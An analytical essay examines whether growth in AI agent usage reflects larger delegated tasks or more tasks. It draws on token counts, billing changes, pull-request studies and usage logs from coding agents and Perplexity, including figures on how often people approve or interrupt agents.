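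The share of requests that call tools is better evidence of how work is organized. A tool call is a model's instruction to outside software, for example to search a folder or query a weather service. Borri and colleagues count a request as agentic if the model stopped to make such a call. These requests used a small share of tokens in 2024 and 52.2% by April 2026. Clark measured requests rather than tokens, for one leading family of models. Customers offered tools in about 55% of requests and the model used them in 83% of those, so 46% of replies ended in a tool call.

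That last figure allows a rough estimate of the number of steps between stops. If every run of tool calls ends in exactly one reply without a call, 46% means about 0.85 tool calls per finished reply, and 90% would mean nine. The average mixes ordinary chats that use no tools with agents that may use hundreds, so it can't show how long the long runs are. It also leaves out runs that a person interrupts. Still, a rising share suggests more steps between stops, unlike a rise in request length.

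### Why longer requests are weak evidence of larger tasks

A language model has no memory between calls, so an agent has to send it the whole history of the job at each step, and that history grows with every action. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, calls this a "context snowball". Sellers store the repeated part, which is known as *caching*, and charge less for reading it again.

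The arithmetic is simple. If an agent starts with *C* tokens of instructions and background, and each step adds *a* tokens to the history, then:

**tokens read over n steps = n × C + a × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2**

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. The table uses invented figures in which each step adds 1,000 tokens. The last column counts a cached token as a tenth of a full-price one, and leaves out the model's replies and any fee for storing the history.

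| Steps | Starting context | Tokens read | Tokens per request | Cached share | Cost in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 145,000 | 14,500 | 87% | 31,600 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,950,000 | 59,500 | 98% | 693,100 |
| 10 | 55,000 | 595,000 | 59,500 | 89% | 117,100 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 quadruples the tokens per request, so larger tasks make requests longer. But in the third row, a ten-step job that starts with 55,000 tokens of background has the same tokens per request as the hundred-step job. An agent can easily start with that much. Clark lists tool definitions and packaged instructions among the things each agent turn carries. A developer who connects a few more tools makes every request longer without asking for any more work.

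The table also shows why token counts overstate the growth of long tasks. The agent reads 41 times as many tokens in the hundred-step job as in the ten-step job, and the buyer pays about 22 times as much. In the four-factor equation, most of that increase goes into compute per unit of work.

Measurements on coding jobs are consistent with this. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Sandy Pentland, Jiaxin Pei and others, found that agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as a model that chats or reasons about code. Most of the cost came from tokens the agents read rather than tokens they wrote, even with caching. When the researchers ran the same agent on the same task several times, the cost varied by a factor of up to 30. Task size can't explain that variation, since the task was identical each time.

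They also asked the agents to predict their own token use before starting. The predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use and were usually too low. How hard a job is for a person didn't reliably predict token use either. Pei's explanation is that agents and human programmers work differently, so some jobs that are simple for people are very hard for agents. This makes it hard to convert tokens into hours of human work, because the number of tokens per hour differs from job to job.

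*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compares token use across different specifications of coding tasks and concludes that careful specification can substantially reduce token use for some tasks. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026), a blog post, describes agents that use extra tokens by repeating a failing step over and over when they should stop.

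Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, which adds output tokens that the user may never see but that sellers bill for. These models went from a negligible share of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late 2025, and Aubakirova and colleagues attribute most of the growth in reply length to reasoning.

### Agents, people and cached text

By August 2026, agents were using about five times as many tokens on OpenRouter as people were. People last used more than agents on February 6, according to figures from Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of data, cited in the same blog post. Over the next six months, agent use rose 14-fold and human use 2.8-fold.

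Most of the difference came from agents re-reading cached text. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* (2026) reports an analysis of the data by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm found that more than 85% of agents' tokens came from the cached prompt, and that cached tokens made up nearly all of the relative growth. Walker, counting differently, put the cached share at about 70%.

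Mboizi (2026), in *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans*, gives the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as $4.00 per million tokens of new input and $0.40 per million tokens of cached input. If people's tokens all cost the full price, agents that use five times as many tokens would cost about 1.9 times as much when 70% of their input is cached, and about 1.2 times as much when 85% is. Mboizi puts the spending ratio at roughly two to one but calls this an untested estimate. People's chats also use some cached text, which would widen the spending gap again.

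The split between agents and people is an estimate. OpenRouter infers who is behind a request from seven behavioural signals and hasn't published their weights. In one week, Hermes Agent used nearly as many tokens as the other 49 applications on OpenRouter's list combined, so a change in how the program handles its history could also look like a change in demand.

Output tokens avoid the re-reading problem, because a model writes each of them once. PPC Land also reports, from OpenAI figures, that the typical firm's output roughly doubled, while the top tenth of firms produced more than 17 times as much as in April 2025. Output is better evidence of real growth than total tokens, but it includes hidden reasoning, and the figures aren't given per request, user or job. The leading firms could therefore be running far more small jobs, much larger ones, or models that reason for longer.

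### What buyers pay, and how they respond to price

The economic models predict what happens when AI work gets cheaper, so it matters whether it has. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked prices on OpenRouter from 2023 to 2025. (Mert Demirer also co-wrote the chaining model.) The price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its initial level in two years. But the average price paid for a million prompt tokens stayed close to $1 throughout 2025, and the average for a million reply tokens ranged from about $2 to $4. These averages exclude caching discounts, which the researchers couldn't observe.

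Both can be true because buyers kept moving to better models. On the researchers' capability index, the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year. Buyers got better work at the same price per token, so the growth in tokens during 2025 can't have been a simple response to lower prices.

In 2026, how far token prices appear to have fallen depends on whose purchases are counted. YipitData, a vendor of market data that tracks large firms' cloud accounts as well as OpenRouter, found that effective token prices fell only 6% in the first five months of the year. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026), an investment research note, estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token has fallen about 60%, as developers moved easier jobs to cheaper open models. Borri and colleagues found that the price per agentic token fell because of more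 caching and more use of cheap models. Caching lowers the average price partly by adding many cheap tokens to the total, so the price of the same job may not have fallen as much as the average.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues also estimated how strongly buyers respond to price. Anyone with enough chips can run an open model, so several companies often sell the same one at different prices. The researchers compared daily tokens across sellers and estimated three elasticities, each holding different things constant.

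| What the comparison holds constant | Price elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 |
| The date and the model | −1.08 |
| Each model on each date, and each seller of each model | −1.11 |

The first estimate is misleading because better models cost more and attract more use, which hides the effect of price. The last, which the researchers prefer, implies that a seller who cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns about 1% more revenue. With a standard error of 0.22, the true elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5 in size, so it is unclear from the data whether the seller's revenue rises or falls.

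The figure also includes customers who switch between sellers of the same model. A seller who cuts its price gains customers mostly this way, and they may not use any more AI in total. The researchers therefore say that the market-wide elasticity is smaller, and read their result as evidence against a short-run *Jevons paradox*, in which a cheaper resource leads people to spend more on it overall. Unless a customer picks a seller, OpenRouter's software picks one, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from buyers. The researchers don't rule out a larger response over years, as firms find new uses for AI.

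The estimate can't show whether customers ran more tasks or larger ones, because its outcome is total tokens per day. It would be the same whether customers sent the same requests to a cheaper seller, sent more requests, or sent longer ones. It also differs from the elasticity in the previous section, which concerned the human time that a step of work requires. That time can fall a long way while token prices stay flat, for example when a model gets more reliable.

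Lisk (2026) instead rebuilt OpenRouter's history from its public pages, adding up each model's daily tokens by week and comparing them with its posted prices. Each observation is one model in one week, rather than one seller of one model on one day. This includes the closed models, most of which the other method can't use because they have a single seller or several charging the same price. But it can't separate the effect of a price change from the effect of anything else that happened to the model that week. Users a model gains after a price cut may also have come from a rival model.

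*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger elasticity, 1.42, but it comes from halving the price of AI in a simulation of the paper's own model, not from buyers' behaviour. If it held for the whole price cut, use would rise about 2.7-fold and spending by about a third. In the model, firms respond to cheaper AI by redesigning their agents with longer reasoning, more context and more tools. The extra demand therefore comes largely from more tokens per job, the factor that is the weakest guide to how much work people hand over.

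### Billing by request and by usage

Sellers of coding tools also had reason to care how much work fits into one request. Until June 2025, the $20 monthly plan of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, included 500 fast requests of any length. Cursor then replaced the fixed number of requests with an allowance of model use, priced at the rates developers pay for tokens. It explained that newer models could use more tokens per request on longer jobs, and that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. GitHub later also moved Copilot, its coding assistant, from counting requests to billing by usage.

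This explanation is plausible, though the company had an interest in justifying higher charges for some customers. It combines two causes that Greenblatt separates, larger jobs and more compute on the same job. The billing change shows that requests were no longer a good measure of cost, but it doesn't show which cause mattered more.

The change in billing may have affected task size. In the delegation-cost model, a fee per request is a fixed cost, while a fee per token is a cost per step. At 500 requests for $20, each request costs 4 cents whether the agent takes three steps or three hundred, so users get the most for their money by putting as much work as possible into each request. Billing by usage removes that incentive and can reverse it, because the agent re-reads its history as it works. In the table above, one 100-step run costs as much as 693,100 full-price tokens, while ten separate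 10-step runs cost 316,000. Splitting the job this way can save more than half, provided somebody has time to start each part and no part needs the history of the others.

Charging for finished work would avoid the problem, but Pei argues that sellers can't yet price it well because they learn a job's cost only after the agent has done it. When buyers pay by usage, they bear that uncertainty instead. PPC Land cites a KPMG survey in which 49% of business leaders said they had scaled back agents when running costs exceeded the value of the work.

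### Pull requests, projects and releases

Programmers keep better records of finished work than most people do. A *pull request* is a proposed set of changes to a shared program. Colleagues review it, usually with the help of automatic tests, and merge it into the main copy if they accept it. Pull requests are therefore among the few public units of work that a person normally checks at the end.

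Sarkar found that companies using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests after its agent became the default way of generating code. According to Cursor's summary of the study, the average number of lines edited and files touched per merged pull request did not change significantly. This suggests that the extra output came from more changes of about the same size. Borri and colleagues, who cite the study, describe a shift in developers' effort from writing code to supervising it.

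However, pull requests can stay the same size while the tasks behind them grow. Reviewers dislike very large changes, and many teams ask for small ones. A developer who used to give an agent five separate instructions might now describe a whole feature once and have the agent submit it in five parts. The number and size of the pull requests would be the same, even though the agent's task had grown. Lines of code are also a rough measure of work, since a one-line fix can take a day to find.

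He and colleagues reported a larger effect in July 2026, with 2.09 times as many pull requests. That count doesn't measure the amount of work. If the average pull request had shrunk by half over the same period, the total amount of changed code would have grown by less than 5%. The gap between 39% and 109% can be read as a trend only if the two studies compared similar developers in similar ways.

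AI's effect on software development gets smaller closer to the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and the number of releases (versions published for others to use) by 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the largest figure for activity, there was about 2.2 times as much coding activity per release as without AI.

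Part of the difference may be that releases now contain more work, in which case products are getting larger. Developers may also be producing code that they later discard, or starting projects that they never publish. People still have to decide what to build, test it with users and agree that it is ready, and writing code faster does little to speed up those steps. Even if releases did get larger, the bounds on any one agent's task need not have changed. A team that reviews each change separately would have had about twice as many changes to check before publishing, but the amount of unchecked work between reviews would not have grown.

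## What the usage logs of coding agents show

Pull requests and releases count what software teams finish, while the logs of coding agents record the instructions people type, what the agent does next, and when it stops. The logs are more useful than token counts for telling larger tasks from more tasks, because they record when a person returns to the work. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, which studied their own products and used language models to estimate how long, complex or valuable each job was.

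### How long agents run before they stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long turns last in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also steady. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It fell to about 42 minutes after mid-January.

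At face value, nearly all the growth in Claude Code over those months came from an increase in the number of turns. The user base doubled between January and mid-February alone. Even if the distribution of turn lengths had not changed, doubling the number of turns would have doubled the number lasting over 45 minutes.

Anthropic explains the flat median by the arrival of new users, who are less experienced and less likely to let the agent work on its own. In an invented example, experienced users' turns average two minutes, newcomers' turns average one, and each group accounts for half of all turns, so the overall average is 1.5 minutes. If experienced users' turns lengthen to an average of three minutes but fall to a quarter of the total, the overall average is still 1.5 minutes. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that most people kept asking for the same small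 things. Following the same people over time would distinguish the two explanations.

The rise at the top was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that better models can't be the only cause, because each launch would then have produced a jump, and suggests that heavy users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious jobs. It guesses that the later dip may have come from the doubled user base bringing in different kinds of sessions, and from people returning from the holidays and switching from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If the second guess is right, people set longer and looser tasks on their own projects.

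Tasks can grow without taking longer to run. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and so may an agent that divides the job among subagents. In *SWE-chat* (2026), an academic dataset of real sessions with coding agents, the agent gave at least one job to a subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. A 45-second turn in early 2026 may therefore contain more work than one from the previous autumn.

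Run time can also overstate task size because it can include time agents spend waiting. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measured run time from customers' Claude Code records and counted idle time. Jellyfish sells analytics to engineering teams and has no AI model of its own. The median run was one minute, the lowest value the method can return. The 99th percentile was 27 minutes, and the 99.9th was 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's figure. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process, and another was running a scheduled check with no output every ten minutes.

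Jellyfish Research also saw the longest turns get longer when a new model came out, which Anthropic did not. With Claude Opus 4.6, the longest turns stayed at about 70 to 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, they rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90, possibly because people were trying out the new model before returning to their usual habits.

Longer turns produced more finished work. In the Jellyfish data, the longest 0.1% of turns averaged 0.40 commits (saved sets of code changes), 20 times the 0.02 average for the shortest 90%. But the long turns lasted at least 94 minutes, compared with about one minute for a typical turn, so they probably produced fewer commits per minute. If the longest turns become twice as long, their tasks have therefore probably less than doubled in size.

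Anthropic compared the longest turns in its usage logs with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It concluded that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that users allow models less autonomy than the models could handle. It also warned that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures human effort and turn length measures the agent's elapsed time. Users may also have good reason to keep tasks short, because the cheapest task size can be far smaller than the largest a model can manage.

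Data on Anthropic's own staff give better evidence of growth in task size. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Since a session has one more uninterrupted stretch than it has interventions, the average number of stretches fell from 6.4 to 4.3. If the amount of work per session stayed the same, each stretch came to contain about 50% more work. Anthropic makes Claude Code, so its staff may be well ahead of its customers in using it.

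### How often people step in

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, but they could switch on full auto-approval instead. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users supervise by approving each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

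Other explanations are possible, some of which Anthropic raises itself. Experienced users may take on harder jobs, which need more correction. The default setting pushed newcomers towards approval, whatever their preference. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to stay, so part of the difference may have been there from the start. The February shares also describe an older product, because an automated check has reviewed actions by default on most paid plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

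If an approval counts as a check, approval settings change task size even when requests stay the same. Suppose every turn has ten actions, and the user either approves each action or auto-approves the whole turn and checks it once. With 20% of turns on auto-approval, a hundred turns include 820 checks on 1,000 actions, or one check per 1.2 actions. At 40%, they include 640 checks, or one per 1.6 actions, so the work between checks rises by 28%.

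Interruptions do little to shorten these stretches, because most sessions have none. If interruptions are independent across turns, a four-turn session has about a 31% chance of at least one when the rate is 9% per turn, and about a 19% chance when it is 5%.

Claude Code stops itself more often than people stop it, and the gap widens as the work gets harder. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex jobs as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, it most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and in 12% of cases it needed a password or other access. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and 17% did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Each answer starts a new task, so a large request can turn into several tasks. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask needless questions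 or ask them at the wrong moments.

To look beyond its own product, Anthropic used Claude to judge whether a person was involved in each of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest jobs, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and that complex jobs may come disproportionately from experienced users, who allow more independence.

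Both percentages are upper limits. Researchers who checked by hand found that Claude had sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none, for example because a transcript contained a customer's message that the system was only analysing. However, a company may also review the work afterwards, where Anthropic can't see it, which would make the true figures higher.

Across the whole sample, 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person in the loop. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures describe individual tool calls rather than whole tasks, and a job with 300 calls had a hundred times the chance of entering the sample that a job with three had. Anthropic couldn't link calls into sessions, so it could not count how many jobs had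 run from start to finish without anyone looking.

### Very large requests on Codex

Turn lengths measure how long the agent worked, but Johnston and colleagues tried to measure how much people asked for. They took a random 0.1% of individual Codex accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and had GPT-5-mini, a small model, estimate how many minutes of active work each request would take an experienced person without AI. They counted the users who sent at least one large request in a month.

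| Estimated human time | December 2025 | May 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one request over 1 hour | 35.4% of users | 70.2% of users | 2.0 times |
| At least one request over 8 hours | 2.1% of users | 25.6% of users | 12 times |

These figures are shares of users, so they don't include the fivefold growth in Codex users. They rise either when users send more requests of the same kind or when a higher proportion of their requests are large.

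A simple model separates the two. Suppose all users are alike and send large requests independently of one another. The number of large requests a user sends in a month then follows a Poisson distribution, and:

**share of users with at least one = 1 − e^(−average number per user)**

**average number per user = −ln(1 − share)**

Between December and May, the mix of requests moved towards longer work. The average number of requests per user for work that would take over one hour rose from 0.44 to 1.21, or 2.8 times. For work over eight hours, it rose from 0.021 to 0.296, or 14 times. More requests of the same mix would have multiplied both averages by the same number. Among requests over one hour, the share over eight hours rose from about 5% to 24%. If requests of every size had grown 2.8-fold, about 6% of users would have sent an eight-hour request in May, but 25.6% did.

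However, users differ in how many requests they send, which weakens this result. The share of users who send at least one large request rises only when lighter users send their first, so it doesn't change when someone goes from ten a month to a hundred. If a few people send most of the requests, moving the share from 35% to 70% takes a much bigger increase in total volume than if users were alike, and that increase would also have produced many more eight-hour requests.

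The next table repeats the calculation for different degrees of unevenness in users' request rates. It assumes that these rates follow a gamma distribution (a standard family of skewed curves), that they were equally uneven in both months, and that every user has the same mix of short and long requests.

| Share of requests sent by the busiest tenth of users | Rise in requests over 1 hour, per user | Rise in requests over 8 hours, per user | Rise in the eight-hour share of requests over 1 hour |
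|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (all alike) | 2.8 times | 14 times | 5.0 times |
| 33% | 4.3 times | 16 times | 3.7 times |
| 44% | 7.3 times | 19 times | 2.5 times |
| 58% | 27 times | 26 times | none |

In the bottom row, the whole change comes from people sending more requests of the same kind. That degree of concentration is plausible. Hollick reports in *The asymmetry of token consumption* that the busiest tenth of Cursor's users accounted for nearly two-thirds of its tokens. Tokens are probably more concentrated than requests, because heavy users also run longer jobs that re-read more text. But the bottom row also requires each active user to send about 26 times as many requests in May as in December, which seems too steep. At companies using Cursor, messages per user rose by less than 50% over eight months. So the mix on Codex probably shifted towards longer tasks, though by less than the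 fivefold that the simple model gives. Requests per user must then have risen more than 2.8-fold.

The sample also changed, because most of the users in May had not been using Codex in December. As the product grew, OpenAI launched desktop apps and opened it to free accounts. Newcomers who mostly ask small questions would hide growth in the size of early users' requests. But newcomers may also arrive with a request like "build me an app to track my stock", which takes ten seconds to type and would take a person days to carry out. The share of very large requests could then rise even if no user changed what they asked for.

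The estimates measure work requested, whether or not the agent completed it. Johnston and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 1,000 puzzles from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty ratings, accounting for a little under half of the variation in each. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the method can distinguish simple tasks from complicated ones. But contest puzzles are short and self-contained, so the test provides little evidence on whether the model can distinguish a six-hour office job from a ten-hour one.

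### Agents side by side and reusable instructions

Part of the growth among the heaviest users comes from running several agents at once, which doesn't make any of the tasks larger. Johnston and colleagues counted agents as concurrent when turns in different conversations overlapped for more than 30 seconds, and recorded each person's peak over one week in June 2026. Outside OpenAI, about two-thirds of users never ran two turns at once (67.4% on business accounts and 63.9% on individual ones), and most of the rest peaked at two. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% never ran more than one agent at a time, and 28.6% peaked at five or more. Like the figures on large requests, a weekly peak shows only that something happened at least once, so someone who ran five agents together for a minute counts the same as someone who did so all week.

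Cursor's users differ in the same way. Cursor reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the 90th percentile of engagement. Of the features it compared, subagents showed the widest gap. On one day in June, 81% of the most engaged users used them, compared with 15% of the second group.

Daily run time combines these effects. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the daily total was about 71 hours, up nearly 88% since early April. Outside the company, run time at the same percentile grew by about 25% for business users and 50% for individuals. A total of 71 hours could come from three agents that each worked all day on one very large task, or from seventy that each worked for an hour on an ordinary one.

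Codex users also began to use *skills*, which are saved instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, that an agent can follow whenever the same kind of job comes up. The share of weekly users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11, and reached 96.2% inside OpenAI. In the delegation-cost model, a skill lowers the fixed cost of a task because the user no longer has to explain it from the beginning. That should mostly bring in more small tasks. A team that has written down a long procedure might also hand over all of it at once, which would make tasks larger. The figures don't distinguish between these two effects.

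Later figures for large customers in OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) show how much of the growth came from new users. Between February and the summer, weekly Codex users grew fivefold in engineering, 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in sales and recruiting, and 26-fold in marketing. The increases outside engineering presumably started from small numbers. In June, the tenth of firms that used AI most intensively produced 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI calls this a proxy for depth of use, but either more requests or larger ones could raise the number of output tokens.

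### What a single instruction sets off

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and occasionally to more than a hundred.

A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, and about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. When the person kept control of execution, Claude took about eight actions per turn. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16. Claude thus worked longest when people had decided the least beforehand,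 but it is unclear from the data whether loose instructions led to long turns or large jobs were harder to specify.

People who knew more about the subject got more work out of each prompt. Claude rated each user's apparent expertise from novice to expert, on evidence such as how precisely they framed a request and who corrected whom. A novice's prompt typically produced five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's produced 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of that gap comes from the kind of work and the kind of person. With task type, task value, occupation, month and model held constant, each of the four steps up the scale added 9% more actions, so experts got about 1.4 times as many actions per prompt as novices, compared with 2.4 times in the raw data.

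Experts also succeeded more often. Among sessions with a clear goal, 15% of novice sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests. Users who can say exactly what they want make the agent more reliable, which in the economic models makes larger tasks worthwhile. The gap between novices and experts also supports Anthropic's explanation of why the median turn length stayed flat, because many new users would bring short turns.

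The average estimated value of a session rose by 27% over the seven months. Claude estimated what each job would cost on a freelance marketplace, using real job postings for comparison. Changes in the kinds of work people did don't fully explain the rise, since value also increased within building software (43%), operating it (34%) and fixing it (32%). But a session's value could rise because it contains more work or because the work would need a specialist with a higher hourly rate. Sessions also contain several turns, so their value could rise through additional turns, which would mean more tasks of the same size.

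A 27% rise in average task size is much smaller than the 14-fold rise in very large Codex requests, but the number of very large tasks can grow faster than the average. Suppose that task sizes are lognormal, a common skewed shape, with a median of five minutes and about one task in twenty taking over an hour. If every task becomes 27% larger, the number of tasks over one hour rises by about 40% and the number over eight hours by about 70%. This still leaves most of the 14-fold rise unexplained. Codex may have changed faster than Claude Code, its mix of users may have changed more over the period, and the two companies may classify large jobs differently.

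The kind of work changed more clearly than its size. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software, including deploying and monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. Some of these jobs are harder to undo than an edit to a local file.

### More messages and harder messages on Cursor

Only Cursor published growth in both the number and the difficulty of requests for the same users. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* summarizes a study, conducted with Suproteem Sarkar, of developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Average weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Low-complexity messages rose by 22% and high-complexity messages by 68%.

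This allows a rough estimate of how much of the growth came from each source. If the counts by complexity are also per user, no group of messages grew faster than 68%, and messages within each group stayed the same size, then the total work requested grew by at most 68%. It would reach that limit only if complex messages were so large that the simple ones added almost nothing to the total. In that case, on the logarithmic count, the 44% rise in messages accounts for about 70% of the growth in work and the shift towards complex messages for about 30%. If complex messages contained five times as much work as simple ones, and the two groups covered all messages, the shift would account for about 22%. Either way, most of the growth came from the number of messages. Complex messages may also have grown larger over the eight months, but a label of simple or complex wouldn't show that.

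When better models appeared, developers first sent more messages of the same difficulty, then moved on to harder work four to six weeks later. Most of the rise in complex messages came in the last six weeks of the study. Melas-Kyriazi suggests that people need time to find out what a new model can do and that firms need time to reorganize around it. The chaining model produces the same order for a different reason, since the hard step becomes reliable later than the easy one. A study that ends soon after a model's release would therefore mostly find growth in the number of tasks and miss the growth in their size.

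The growth was uneven across kinds of work.

| Category of message | Growth, July 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 62% |
| Architecture | 52% |
| Code review | 51% |
| Learning | 50% |
| User interface and styling | 15% |

Melas-Kyriazi's explanation is that AI writes more code, which people then need to document, understand and review. If so, some of the demand for AI work comes from earlier AI work. For example, a developer who accepts a large change from an agent may then ask for an explanation and a review, so one request leads to two more. This kind of growth adds tasks without adding projects. By contrast, the growth in architecture work may be a sign of larger tasks, since these requests concern how a whole system fits together.

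Later figures suggest that the units of finished work have grown too. Sarkar's earlier study of Cursor found no significant change in the size of merged pull requests. In Cursor's own index, however, the median pull request more than doubled in size during 2026, while AI edits per developer nearly tripled. The two measurements cover different periods and perhaps different users. When a pull request is twice as long, reviewers have to either read more or skim more of it.

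Larger pull requests can come from a series of instructions rather than a single large one. Cursor also looked at cloud agents, which work on a remote computer while the user does something else. In June 2026, about a third of one-turn conversations led to a pull request, compared with more than four-fifths of those with 12 or more turns. Teams merged 67% of the pull requests from one-turn conversations and 59% of those from the longest, so roughly 22% of one-turn conversations produced accepted work, compared with at least 47% of the longest. People presumably abandon conversations that start badly, which explains some of the difference. Even so, a good deal of finished work came from a dozen or more exchanges, with a person reading the result and replying each time.

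### Work that runs without a conversation

The studies mostly cover sessions where a person types to an agent. Anthropic's June study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and plans to develop a way to measure. The February study's turn lengths and the Codex run times also come from interactive sessions. None of these figures therefore include, for example, an agent that answers each incoming support ticket.

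A few such jobs appear in Anthropic's sample of API calls, because that sample doesn't depend on conversations. Claude scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how far the agent seemed to act without explicit human instructions. Several of the most autonomous groups were standing tasks. Routine health checks on a computer system scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Watching an inbox and alerting staff to urgent messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 and 2.2, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

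A person could do most of these actions in seconds, so they would count as very small tasks if measured by human-equivalent hours per request, but could count as very large if measured by turn length. The agent that Jellyfish Research found running a check every ten minutes had a run among the longest 0.1%, although it had done almost nothing.

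## What matched comparisons and surveys show outside coding

Programmers can check an agent's work quickly by compiling the program and running its tests. Few other jobs have a similarly quick check. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents and concluded that most agents work without a fast, automatic signal of whether they are right. Mistakes by an agent that handles insurance approvals, for example, may show up only later, as financial losses or delays for patients. The chaining model predicts smaller tasks where checking time grows with task size, so the growth in task size on Codex or Claude Code may not carry over to legal, financial or administrative work.

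### The same request sent to two products

Across 10,000 pairs of sessions, Perplexity's agent ran for an average of 26 minutes and its search assistant for 33 seconds. Yang and colleagues drew the pairs from 100,000 people who had used both the agent and the search assistant between late February and late May 2026. In each pair, the same person had opened a session in both products with messages that could differ in little more than punctuation and spacing. The median running times were only nine minutes for the agent and 14 seconds for the search assistant, so a minority of long runs raises both averages.

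Because the search assistant and the agent get the same request, this 48-fold gap measures the difference in machine work per job, not whether people ask for larger jobs. In the four-factor equation, it mostly raises the compute per unit of work. The agent also does more of the job. If someone wants a spreadsheet of competitors' prices, the search assistant finds the prices and leaves the user to build the spreadsheet, while the agent does both.

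People also sent the agent more messages, 5.3 per session compared with 2.8 for the search assistant. On a logarithmic scale, the extra messages account for about a sixth of the gap in running time, and longer runs per message account for the rest. The extra messages are surprising, since an agent that finished the whole job by itself should have needed fewer replies.

Yang and colleagues suggest that people who receive a finished draft then check it and add to it. They classified about 15,500 follow-up messages from pairs in which both sessions had several turns. Requests for an additional part made up 14.2% of follow-ups to the agent and 12.5% of those to the search assistant, while requests to verify the result made up 10.5% and 9.7%, respectively. These differences fit the explanation but are small, and the overall mix of follow-ups was nearly the same in both products.

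Users stopped the agent while it was working in 3.7% of its sessions, compared with 3.4% of search sessions. If no session had more than one stop, that is about 0.7% of messages to the agent, far below the 5% to 9% of turns that people interrupt in Claude Code. Yang and colleagues take the low rate as a sign of trust. It could also mean that people had left the agent running unwatched, or that an office task gives them less to react to before it is finished.

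### How much work the agent took over

Yang and colleagues also estimated how long each job would have taken a person who had only the search assistant. They assigned a fixed number of human minutes to each action the agent took, such as 15 for writing a new file, 10 for editing one and 5 for running a command, and no time for looking things up. This gave 269 minutes per job. They estimated 36 minutes with the agent, which included the 26 minutes it ran and an assumed 10 minutes for a person to write the request and review the result.

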